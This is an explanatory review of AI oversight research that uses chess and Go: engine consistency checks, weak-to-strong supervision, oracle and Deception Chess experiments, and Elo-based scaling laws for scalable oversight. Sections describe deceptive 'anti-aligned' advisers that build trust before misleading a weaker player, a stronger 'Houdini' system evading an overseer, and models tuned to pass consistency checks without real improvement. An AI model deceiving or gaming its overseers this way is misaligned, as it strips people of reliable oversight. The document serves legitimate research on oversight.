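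In each of 200 realistic positions, searched for up to 15 minutes, no consistency rule was broken beyond some depth. That depth varied by position, and a pair of evaluations that agreed at one depth could disagree at the next. In a position from a game by Magnus Carlsen, the evaluations of the original and its mirror image matched, within the team's usual tolerance, at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20, Stockfish put White 0.66 pawns ahead in the original and Black 2.17 pawns ahead in the mirror image, where the colours are swapped. The evaluations matched again at 21, differed at 22 and 24, and matched at every depth from 25 to 30. By the Lichess cut-offs, the position is equal according to one depth-20 evaluation and an advantage according to the other, so its label at that depth would depend on which version Stockfish evaluated.

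### Why equivalent positions get different scores

Stockfish considers legal moves in an order that partly depends on the squares the pieces stand on, so changing the board changes the order. Alpha-beta pruning and the engine's other shortcuts then skip different lines, and the search can reach a different score.

Martin and colleagues tested this explanation by editing Stockfish to generate moves in the same order for a position and its mirror image. At depth 10, this eliminated 95% of the differences in the random positions and 64% in those from Lichess. At depth 20, it eliminated only 10% and 5%, although it reduced about half of the differences to a small amount.

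At depth 20, the median difference between Stockfish's scores for random positions and their mirror images was zero. The average difference was higher than at depth 10 because of a few extreme cases in which Stockfish found a forced checkmate on one board but not the other. These cases made up more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of those from Lichess. Such a miss affects a win, draw or loss label only if the search that overlooked the checkmate did not already score the position as winning.

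Martin and colleagues conclude that the differences result from how the search works and are not a bug. Stockfish's developers could force a symmetrical move order, but this would slow the engine without making it stronger. That is a fair judgment of the code, but a wrong label does the same damage to an experiment whether it comes from a programming mistake or from a search that stopped too early. For labeling, the replication suggests that searches to depth 20 or more on positions from real games seldom give badly inconsistent scores, and that scoring both a position and its mirror image can expose some of the labels that are still unstable.

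### Language models that evaluate positions

Language models can be much weaker at chess than engines, so researchers can directly compare the models' consistency with their accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) did this for six models, with Stockfish 16.1 at depth 10 as the reference. The figures below come from its 2026 revision.

The team gave each model 500 pairs of positions for each transformation and asked for an evaluation in centipawns. For rotation, left-right reflection and colour swapping, they kept only pairs whose Stockfish scores were within 60 to 80 centipawns of each other. This removed many cases in which the reference engine's own scores were inconsistent. Two more tests compared a position written in standard chess notation with the same position described in words, and two positions one move apart.

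All six models failed on positions rotated by 180 degrees. At most 10.6% of the rotated pairs received scores within 300 centipawns of each other. The models refused to score 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 before rotation. They nearly always refused because they misidentified the position as illegal, and in 818 cases they reported more than one king for one side. The models apparently misread the notation before they could evaluate the position.

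Hu and colleagues averaged the gaps on the other four transformations into a stability error and compared it with the accuracy error, the average distance from Stockfish's evaluation. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of pairs within 300 centipawns for colour swaps, reflections and changes of format. Refusals and failed calls count against a model in this column.

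| Model | Accuracy error (centipawns) | Stability error (centipawns) | Pairs within 300 centipawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 81% |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 70% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 40% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 44% |

The two errors rank the models in the same order except for the first two places. If this held generally, an overseer without the correct answers could rank models by how rarely they contradict themselves.

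The match between the stability and accuracy rankings is weaker than it looks. The test on positions one move apart compares the change in a model's score with the change in Stockfish's, so a quarter of the stability error depends on Stockfish. Without that test, Grok's stability error is slightly lower than Gemini's (593 against 595). DeepSeek ranks first by the share of pairs within 300 centipawns but fourth in accuracy. Only the difference between the four better models and the two worse ones is large on every measure.

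Each model scored each position only once, so the study cannot distinguish inconsistency from variation between repeated calls. Gemini reasoned before answering, but the others apparently did not. All the answers date from late November 2025, and newer models may do better.

### How often a violation changes the move

An engine label is often a best move, which can stay the same even when the engine's scores contradict each other. Suppose an engine scores its two best moves at 0.8 and 0.5 in one position, and the corresponding moves at 0.2 and −0.1 in a rotated copy. The gap of 0.6 is a severe violation, but the engine chooses the same move both times. Now suppose the scores are 0.35 and 0.30 in the first position, and 0.30 and 0.33 in the copy. The engine changes its move, but its evaluations of the two positions differ by only 0.02, which is below every threshold in the tables.

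Fluri and colleagues show that a violation can coincide with a serious blunder, as with the rook move to e8, but don't count how often this happens. Comparing the moves chosen in the original position and the copy would not show how often this happens either, because a position may have two equally good moves, and an engine can choose a different one each time without making a mistake.

Each of the generated pawnless positions has eight pieces, one more than the largest tablebase mentioned earlier covers. If the positions had three pieces a side instead of four, a six-piece tablebase would give the true value of every position and every move. Researchers could then look up, for each violation, whether the engine's move threw away a win or a draw in either copy of the position. They could also count the mistakes that the check missed.

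The tablebase study by Haque and colleagues is loosely consistent with the idea that most large violations leave the result of the game unchanged. In endgames with three or four pieces, Leela's strong network at 400 visits made a mistake that changed the result in about 0.003% of positions. Fluri and colleagues found gaps above 0.5 about 30 times as often in their pawnless positions. The true ratio could be quite different, because the endgames had fewer pieces than those positions and the networks probably differed.

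### What passing a check does not prove

An engine that scores every position at 0 would pass all four checks perfectly, even though its scores carry no information about the positions. Its scores would match before and after a forced move, in every rotated copy, in every mirror image, and before and after any move it recommends.

A slightly better program adds up the usual values of a player's pieces (nine for a queen, five for a rook and so on) and subtracts the opponent's total. Rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the material, so the program passes those two checks exactly and is more consistent on them than Leela. It fails the other checks only when a move captures a piece or promotes a pawn.

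The reason is that checks compare errors with each other. Suppose two equivalent positions have the true value v, and the engine scores them at v + b + n₁ and v + b + n₂, where b is an error that both scores share and n₁ and n₂ are errors that differ. The gap is then

|(v + b + n₁) − (v + b + n₂)| = |n₁ − n₂|

The shared error cancels, however large it is. Only the part of the error that depends on how the position is presented remains visible.

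In their language-model study, Hu and colleagues give the example of a position that Stockfish scores at −447 centipawns for White, and +425 after a colour swap. DeepSeek's scores of −150 and +150 pass the check exactly, although they differ from Stockfish's by 297 and 275 centipawns. Claude gave −450 for both, which fails the check badly, although the first score is within 3 centipawns of Stockfish's.

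Strong engines can also make the same error in both positions that a consistency check compares. Leela, for example, evaluated the corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle as lost for White, who has a forced win. Its network would receive almost the same input for the mirror image, so it would very probably repeat the mistake and pass the mirror-image check. The recommended-move check would probably also miss the error, because Leela would still evaluate the position as lost after its preferred move.

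A violation rate gives only a minimum for the error rate. In the mirroring check, about 40 of the 400,000 pairs had a gap above 0.25, so at least about 40 of the 800,000 scores, or 0.005%, were off by more than 0.125. The check cannot show whether the true share is just above that or hundreds of times higher. Fluri and colleagues warn more generally against trusting future models just because they pass simple checks.

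A developer can also make a model pass a consistency check without making it much better. An engine could pass the board-transformation check by reporting its average score over all eight orientations of a pawnless position. If the position is a win and the engine scores it 0.8 in half of the orientations and 0.2 in the other half, the average is 0.5. The worst error shrinks from 0.8 to 0.5, but the contradiction that would have revealed the error is gone. Training a model on the rules used to test it could have a similar effect. In the forecasting experiments, a prompt that made GPT-4 more consistent on negated questions did not make it more consistent on paraphrased ones, so a model trained to pass some checks may still fail others.

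## Weaker players who rely on stronger advisers

A player who takes advice from an engine is usually too weak to check it, and people would be in the same position if they took advice from a superhuman AI system. The player has to judge the advice by how sensible a move looks or how earlier suggestions turned out.

### The oracle proposal

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes building advisers of this kind, some of them deceptive. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that can act only by exchanging messages with people. An oracle with bad aims could still do harm through its answers.

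The design has four AIs trained by self-play in the manner of AlphaZero: a player that receives advice, its opponent, and two oracles with much more computing power. The friendly oracle is trained to help the player win, and the "anti-aligned" oracle is trained to make the player lose. At the start of each game, the player is randomly assigned one of the oracles. It knows the odds but not which oracle it has. Before every move, the oracle sends a message, which could be a single move, several moves, or moves with reasons.

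Miller and colleagues set the chance that the oracle is friendly so that a player who always ignored its advice would do better than one who always followed it. The experiment would test whether some strategy in between beats ignoring the oracle. It would also measure how high that chance must be before the player starts to listen. If the player ignored all advice whenever the chance was below 40%, that would be a worse sign for oracles in general than if the player did so only below 20%.

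To test whether the player uses the advice at all, the experimenter could make it choose a move before reading the message, then let it only keep that move or switch to one of the oracle's. The team also expects misleading results from lost positions, where a player loses nothing by following any adviser. They suggest recording the player's estimated winning chances, or using a version of Go in which the player maximises the final score and can always do worse.

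A simple game shows why trust is difficult. A player may open two doors out of many. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The oracle knows what is behind each door and suggests one before each choice. A friendly oracle suggests the door with the great prize first. An anti-aligned oracle won't, because the player would gain more from the great prize than they could lose by being misled about the small one. The player can therefore follow the first suggestion and trust the second only if the first led to the great prize. With 100 doors, the first door suggested is more likely than any other to hide the great prize as long as the probability that the oracle is friendly is above 1%.

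In another version of the game, one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens it second, and the trap does far more harm than the great prize does good. An anti-aligned oracle would give away the great prize to win the player's trust, so good advice on the first door no longer shows which oracle the player has. Chess is closer to this version, since one bad move can lose everything gained by 20 good ones.

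With a human player, both oracles would also need to know how people judge chess moves. The anti-aligned oracle has to find moves that look good but turn out badly a few moves later. If it builds trust with strong moves for too long, the player may reach a position they can win without help. The friendly oracle can have trouble convincing the player, because the best move sometimes looks strange to people and an anti-aligned oracle can send any message that a friendly one can.

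Miller and colleagues did not build the oracles, so the paper has no results. They warn that developers who learn to outsmart a chess oracle might wrongly conclude that they could handle a far more general one.

### Deception Chess

In 2023 a few people tried something similar with human advisers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested testing whether people play better chess with advice from three experts, two of whom are lying. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023), posted in November on the online forum LessWrong, describes the first game. A player faced a computer opponent and discussed the moves with three advisers in an online chat. One adviser was honest, and the other two tried to make the player lose. The opponent was meant to be stronger than the player and weaker than the advisers.

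| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Roughly 800–900 on the US Chess Federation scale | New to chess |
| Advisers | Roughly 1500–1600 on the same scale | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Computer opponent | Komodo 12, nominally 1600, in the organiser's estimate 1200–1300 | Komodo 10, nominally 1400 but probably weaker |
| Time limit | 3 hours, of which about 2.5 used | 3 hours, of which just over 2 used |
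| Result | Player won | Player lost |

In the first game, the player concentrated on judging the moves rather than the advisers, and avoided positions that looked risky. He found evaluating a suggestion much easier than finding a good move himself. He won, but at the end he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceptive advisers was the honest one. That adviser had mostly suggested good moves to gain his trust, and the computer's position collapsed before the adviser could exploit it.

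At one point the honest adviser recommended a queen move, and a deceptive adviser talked the player out of it by making up a danger that the queen might get trapped. The participants later analysed the game with an engine and found that the danger was real, so the lie had saved the player from a serious mistake. Honest advice can be worse than deceptive advice, so the experimenter needs an engine to evaluate the advice as well as a record of who was lying.

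The second player had trouble with chess notation and sometimes played a different move from the one the advisers meant. With time running out on move 22, he followed a deceptive adviser's suggestion to take a rook, though the honest adviser had called the move a horrible blunder. It let the computer take his queen, and the computer checkmated him 12 moves later. He was sure one adviser was lying but hadn't realised that two were.

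The organiser thought that confusion about notation and the short time limit had distorted the result. A commenter disagreed, arguing that people who rely on AI advice about a hard problem will also be confused and short of time, so the experiment should include these difficulties, and that preventing such errors is the advisers' job. Another commenter replied that a beginner who keeps misreading the notation would lose even with three honest advisers, and compared the test to giving a programming task to someone who has never written code. The first commenter answered that people may understand the alignment of superintelligent systems about as little as that person understands programming.

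Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. A test of whether a novice with advisers can succeed at all should include the confusion. Measuring the harm done by deception requires a comparison with the same novice and three honest advisers, which neither game had. It would also help to know how each player does without any advice.

The organiser completed only these two games, which show almost nothing about how often such players win. Even if the players, advisers and opponents had been the same both times, one win in two games is compatible with a true win rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%. Distinguishing a 60% win rate from a 50% one takes about 390 games in each condition, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If four people spend two and a half hours on each game, that is about 3,900 person-hours per condition.

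### How much a few moves are worth

*On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) measures how much it helps White to copy a strong engine's move a limited number of times per game, at carefully chosen moments.

| Engine moves per game | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.91 |

By the Elo formula, one engine move in this study is worth about 115 rating points, and four are worth nearly 400. The study gave players only good help, so it doesn't test whether they can recognise bad advice. But if a few good moves can change a result this much, a deceptive adviser probably needs only a few bad ones to do the same, which leaves the player little evidence for judging the adviser.

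Several people on LessWrong suggested replacing whole games with single positions. A position takes minutes, and the player can't use the results of earlier advice to work out which adviser is lying. If the player commits to a move before seeing the advice, as Miller and colleagues propose, an engine can also score the first choice, the advice and the final choice separately.

With those marks the experimenter can count how often a player follows wrong advice and how often he or she rejects right advice. Suppose a player finds the best move in 40% of positions, and an adviser suggests it in 70%. Following every suggestion gives a score of 70%. Another player follows 90% of the right suggestions and 30% of the wrong ones, and otherwise keeps the original move. If that move is right 40% of the time when the adviser is wrong, the score is

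0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.714

If the player follows only 80% of the right suggestions, the score falls to 0.644. A player can therefore catch most of the wrong advice and still do worse than someone who follows everything.

### Engines that play alongside a weaker partner

Even an honest adviser can fail by suggesting moves that the player doesn't know how to follow up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem using engines as both partners. The weak partner was Maia 1100, a network that imitates Lichess players rated around 1100. The strong partner was a small version of Leela with 1,500 nodes of search, which the team estimated at about 3050 Elo.

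The study used two games for teams of two. In the tag team, a coin toss before each move decides which partner plays it, and the partners cannot consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong partner (the brain) names a type of piece and the weak one (the hand) chooses a move for a piece of that type. In both games, the opposing team paired Leela with another copy of Maia 1100.

The team built three partners to replace Leela:

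- Tree runs a search that uses only Maia's own policy and evaluations.
- Expector considers who might make the next moves, predicts those moves with copies of the other players, and picks the option with the highest average winning chance.
- Attuned is Leela after further training on 10,000 games played by mixed teams of Leela and Maia.

The table shows each partner's share of the points. The team results have standard errors of up to 1.5 percentage points.

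| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 55–56% | 12.5% or 4.5% |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

(The paper gives two slightly different figures for two of the hand-and-brain scores. Attuned has a separate version for each game, hence its two scores against Leela.)

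All three partners beat Leela in the team games, although Leela easily beats them in ordinary chess. Tree is the clearest case, since it scored half a point in 100 games against Leela but was still the better partner. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, because a second Maia did very badly in the strong partner's place.

Hamade and colleagues also measured how much winning chance each player lost per move. In the Expector's tag-team games, the Expector lost 1.37 percentage points per move and the opposing Leela lost 1.16. The Expector's partner lost 3.37 points per move, while the Maia on Leela's team lost 4.21. The Expector's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, but it more than made up the difference through the two weak players' moves. A copy of Leela graded the moves, which probably makes Leela's own moves look better than they were, but the main result does not depend on this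 grading because the rules of the game decided who won.

Much of the gain came from leading the opposing Maia into mistakes. A version of the Expector that tried only to induce mistakes by the other team's weak player scored 62.5%, while one that tried only to help its own partner scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, Tree's instructions made its partner's moves slightly worse than those Maia would have chosen alone, but led the opponents into larger mistakes. The scores therefore measure how well a strong engine handles both weak partners and weak opponents, and only partly how well it gives advice a weak player can use.

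The partners also performed worse with players they were not built for. An Expector built for Maia 1100 scored 53.0% with Maia 1900, compared with 65.5% for an Expector built for Maia 1900. Tree fell to 41.5% in the same test. With a weakened Stockfish that matched Maia 1100 in strength but not in style, the Expector and Attuned built for Maia both scored 44.0%, which made them worse partners than Leela. The team then tested the Expector with 23 models that imitate individual Lichess players, using the nearest standard Maia to model each one. The median score was 53.3%, and the Expector's lead was statistically significant in 18 cases. No humans played as partners in these experiments, and a real person might differ from Maia more than these models do.

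### Choosing between two advisers

A player with several advisers has to decide whom to follow when they disagree. Between 2005 and 2008, teams of a person and a chess program, known as centaurs, won a series of "freestyle" tournaments, although the programs were already stronger than any human. Players on these teams said it helped to know where they were better than their program and where they were worse.

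*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) simulated this decision. Maia 1900 stood in for the human and Leela for the program, both without search. When the two chose the same move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a "manager" picked one of their moves. The team played 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish, one with each colour from each of 500 openings. In the first experiment, Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

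| Who chooses | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.400 |
| Leela alone | 0.352 |
| Stockfish 14 as manager, depth 1 | 0.478 |
| Stockfish 14 as manager, best result at greater depth | 0.501 |
| Trained manager | 0.544 |
| Look-ahead manager | 0.799 |

The trained manager was a network that learned from game results which adviser to follow. It saw the position but not the suggested moves. The look-ahead manager played out both suggestions to the end of the game, using a model of the opponent. This manager would be unavailable in a real game, but it shows how much better the choices could have been.

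Stockfish at depth 15 would have scored 0.942 playing the games itself, yet as a manager it did little better than Stockfish at depth 1. Shoresh and Loewenstein put this down to the "curse of knowledge". Stockfish scores a move assuming that strong play follows, but here Maia or Leela had to continue the game. The same problem affects engine labels for advice. An engine may label a complicated winning move right and a simpler one wrong, even though a weak player would win more often after the simpler move. Experiments in which the weaker player has to carry on alone therefore need to check the engine's labels against game results.

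The trained manager had an advantage over Stockfish because it learned from games with these two team members against this opponent. This kind of overseer could also work without understanding the advice, but it needs many games with known results.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with stronger versions, against stronger opponents. At the first step up, Stockfish and the trained manager both still beat Leela alone, with Stockfish ahead, but at the next two steps neither did. The look-ahead manager still made large gains, though it rarely chose Maia. Apparently Maia still suggested a few valuable moves, but the other managers could no longer pick them out.

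### Oversight as a contest between unequal players

The results so far come from particular pairs of players. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, propose a general model of how an overseer's chances depend on the gap in ability. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a usually stronger Houdini, the system that tries to get past it. Every AI model has two ratings for a given game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. The Elo formula converts the difference between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's into the Guard's probability of winning. Both of these task ratings depend on a model's general ability, which also has an Elo rating, g:

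- Below a threshold g₁, the model cannot play the game, and its task rating is flat at E₁.
- Between g₁ and g₂, the task rating rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁).
- Above g₂, more general ability no longer helps, and the task rating is flat at E₂.

The slope α = (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁) is the number of points a player gains at the task for each point of general ability. If α is 2, a lead of 100 points in general ability becomes a lead of 200 points at the task, and the expected score rises from 0.64 to 0.76. Above g₂, a lead in general ability gives no advantage at the task. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superhuman system can't beat a careful adult.

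### The test on a solved game

Engels and colleagues first tested the shape of this curve on Counting-to-21, a variant of Nim. Two players take turns removing one to four tokens from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last token wins. The winning strategy is to leave the opponent a multiple of five, so every position has an exact label. The first player takes one token, leaving 20, and then answers each move of k tokens by taking 5 − k, which brings the pile to 15, 10, 5 and 0.

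The work on Nim described earlier found that neural networks struggle to learn games of this kind by self-play. Here each language model received the rules and wrote a short program to play the game, rather than choosing moves itself. The program read the moves so far and returned the next one, and the programs then played each other. The measure of general ability was the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

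The results showed the three expected phases. The weakest models were on a low plateau, the middle ones improved with general ability, and the strongest had already found the optimal strategy. Some weaker models did not fit the curve well, which the team attributes partly to the Arena ratings, since people may vote for the more pleasing answer.

The test supports the shape of the curve for one very small game. A program with an error lost automatically, so the low plateau may reflect poor coding as much as poor play. The strategy is also widely known, and the strongest models may have remembered it from their training text. Most importantly, the game involves no oversight, because both players have the same task. The test therefore provides little evidence about how the Guard's and the Houdini's ratings would differ in real oversight. The models in the paper also span only 274 points of general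 ability, from 1103 to 1377, while the theory covers gaps of up to 2,000.

### Overseeing in steps

The theory addresses a plan that Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. Each trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. The plan resembles the bootstrapping tried on chess puzzles, and it works only if every step succeeds.

Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first Guard and the target, and n the number of equal steps. Assume a slope of 1 for both roles. Let b be the advantage that the game gives to a Guard over a Houdini with the same general ability. In each step the Guard is then Δ/n − b points behind, and the chance that all n steps succeed is

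P(n) = [1 + 10^((Δ/n − b)/400)]^(−n)

For a gap of 500 points, the formula gives these chances:

| Steps | b = 0 | b = 200 | b = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 36.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 18.4% | 49.5% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 16.4% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13.5% | 47.4% |

Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the game favours neither side, because extra steps only add chances to fail. Extra steps help when the game favours the Guard. As that advantage grows, the best number of steps rises towards Δ × ln(10)/400, or about 2.9 for an Elo gap Δ of 500. Ordinary chess gives neither role much advantage. White's average score of 0.51 in the cheating study corresponds to about 7 Elo points. An overseer therefore needs a task easier than the one it oversees, such as judging a move instead of finding it.

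The formula multiplies the chances of the steps as if they were independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors accumulate or shrink. Giving each role a single rating also implies that a stronger Houdini is harder for every Guard. Go has a counterexample. Programs trained only to exploit the engine KataGo have beaten it, yet people beat those programs easily, as Shoresh and Loewenstein mention.

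The chain also requires each success to produce a trustworthy overseer for the next step. In the first Deception Chess game, the player won but would still have picked one of the lying advisers as the one he trusted most.

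## How far results from chess and Go carry over to open-ended tasks

Open-ended tasks, such as writing a large program or drafting a policy, have many acceptable answers and no engine to grade them. Findings from chess and Go apply to such tasks only if they don't depend on features peculiar to games. The most direct evidence comes from studies that applied the same method to a game and to a non-game task.

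### The same methods in three settings

Burns and colleagues ran their weak-to-strong experiment on chess puzzles, 22 language tasks and reward modelling. The language tasks were yes/no questions about subjects such as ethics, science and common sense. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, and developers use its predictions to train chatbots. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to real supervision, because only people's judgement determines which answer is correct.

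| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with direct training | Over 20% even across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some narrow gaps | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Stays low |
| Bootstrapping | Small gain | Large gain | No gain |
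| Most successful method | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Extra training on the conversations |

The confidence loss is meant to stop the student from simply copying its supervisor. In ordinary training, the student learns to match the weak label. With the confidence loss, it learns to match a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer is its current prediction turned into a yes (1) or no (0), and α, the weight on that answer, is at most 0.75. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student leans clearly towards true. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training reinforces the student's view over the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student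 was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary training.

Burns and colleagues turned predictions into yes or no by setting the cut-off so that exactly half of the examples in each batch counted as yes. This works because they had already balanced the tasks. They note that the balancing step is practical only when there are few possible answers. A chess model chooses from about thirty legal moves, and nobody knows in advance how often each kind of move should be right. The balancing step made little difference on most language tasks, so a version without it might work on chess, but the reported gains come from the language tasks.

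In reward modelling, the most successful method was to first train the student on the text of the conversations, without people's ratings. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

A team that tested its methods only on chess would have ranked bootstrapping first, although it added little or nothing in the other two settings. The team would also have concluded that larger students recover less of the gap, when on the language tasks they recovered more. Training on easy examples brought no progress on hard chess puzzles, but large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the language tasks.

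Some of these differences may come from the training setup rather than the tasks. The chess students trained for five epochs on single moves. The language students trained for two epochs on the supervisor's probabilities, ending early if their agreement with the supervisor on held-out examples stopped improving. The reward models trained for one epoch. In the last two settings, many students improved at first, then got worse as they learned their supervisor's mistakes. Using gold labels to stop training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling. Five epochs may have given the chess students more time to learn such mistakes. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question.

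### Later studies that cross between tasks

Few later studies apply the same supervision method to both games and other tasks, and those that do don't include truly open-ended tasks. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested their trust functions, which filter out unreliable weak labels, on chess puzzles, multiple-choice knowledge questions and competition maths. The table shows recovery for the largest student in each case. Recovery is the share of the gain from gold-label training that weak labels achieve.

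| Task | Student | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | OLMo 2, 13B | 12% | 96% |
| World knowledge | Qwen3, 14B | 87% | 101% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo 2, 13B | 70% | 76% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3, 14B | 96% | 110% |
| Maths | Qwen3, 8B | 84% | 91% |

Filtering helped in every row, so the ranking of the two methods carried over here, but the size of the gain did not. For the same OLMo 2 student, filtering added 84 points on knowledge questions and 6 on chess. The chess test was also easier for the filter in one respect, because the trust function was trained and used on puzzles from the same source. On knowledge and maths, it was trained on one benchmark and then applied to answers to questions from others.

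All three tasks have a final answer that a program can check against an answer key. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used only chess to study why the filter works, partly because models may have seen the questions in public knowledge and maths benchmarks during pretraining.

Engels and colleagues extended their Elo model of oversight from the counting game to four other contests. When the overseen system was 400 Elo points stronger, the estimated chance of successful stepwise oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a war game. A success rate measured on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even when the same theory describes both.

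Skills can also carry over from chess. In *ChessArena* (2025), training a language model on chess raised its score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, from 25.9 to 48. The gain was largest on medium-sized puzzles, from 12.1 to 55.4, and almost nil on the largest. Some kinds of chess training lowered scores on two coding benchmarks, and mixing in chess data slightly lowered a maths score. These results don't show whether findings about supervision carry over too, because they don't test whether a weak supervisor could have trained the model on either chess or logic puzzles.

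### Consistency checks outside games

Consistency checks need no gold labels, so they should be easier to apply to other tasks than methods that depend on an engine. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts on 380 sets of related questions. The table gives the share of sets with a strong violation, which they defined as one above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
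|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | The same event has the same probability, however worded | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Some quantities only move one way, e.g. a world record cannot get slower | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The team repeated each question and used the median answer. Asking the same question four times produced less than 20% as many strong violations as paraphrasing it, so randomness explains only a small part of the result.

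The high rate for Bayes' rule partly reflects how Fluri and colleagues measured it. For negation, a violation is strong if the sum of the two probabilities differs from 1 by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the measure is the square root of the difference between P(A given B) × P(B) and P(B given A) × P(A), so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough. If P(A) is 0.5, P(B) is 0.4 and P(A given B) is 0.6, then P(B given A) should be 0.48, and an answer of 0.38 counts as a strong violation. The 58.8% also comes from just 51 sets of questions, so its standard error is about 7 points.

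GPT-4 contradicted itself far more often than Leela did. A difference of 0.2 in probability corresponds to 0.4 on Leela's scale from −1 to 1. Even on board transformations, the check where Leela was least consistent at this level, only 0.6% of positions had a gap above 0.25. GPT-4 contradicted itself on paraphrased questions more than 20 times as often. Consistency checks worked on both systems, but a chess engine's low violation rates don't predict how consistent a language model will be.

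Nobody could check the forecasts against the truth at the time. Fluri and colleagues had excluded any question in their main source that resolved before 2025, because the models might already have seen the answers, and some of the remaining questions concerned events as late as 2050. The checks were designed for this situation, but without the true answers the team could not find out whether the less consistent forecasts were also less accurate.

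In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then decided again for versions of each suspect with a better or worse criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), it refused bail but would have granted it to the same person with a worse record. Fluri and colleagues think the rate is low because a few features describe each suspect, which lets the model apply a simple rule. That rule could be consistent and still be a bad way to decide bail, which is hard to check because nobody learns whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended, and people disagree about what a fair decision is.

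"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" also tested a smaller model that predicts whether a court case involves a human-rights violation. Paraphrasing a random fact of the case changed the verdict only when the model's predicted probability of a violation was close to 50%. Paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" verdicts and 7% of its "violation" verdicts. This targeted search found failures that random tests missed, as the genetic algorithm did for chess positions.

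### What happened once the forecasts resolved

Later work compared consistency with accuracy on questions that had already resolved. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 they had generated from news articles. All the questions were about events after the models' training data ended.

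They measured a contradiction by how much a gambler could win from it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, the gambler can sell a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. For a question and its negation, with forecasts p and q, their measure is

V = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 give V = 0.01, the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 give V = 0.057, although both pairs' sums differ from 1 by 0.1. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where an error of a few percentage points can mean forecasting that a rare event is impossible.

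The Brier score measured accuracy as the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. More consistent forecasters had better scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, while other checks gave little information.

Paleka and colleagues tried to use the correlation to improve accuracy by making a forecaster more consistent. The forecaster answered related questions and adjusted its answers until the gambler could no longer profit. It became more consistent on the checks it optimised for, but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Better models are probably both more consistent and more accurate, so consistency can indicate which of several models is better even if increasing it doesn't improve them. The team also published 3,000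 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, so nobody can mark the answers for accuracy before then.

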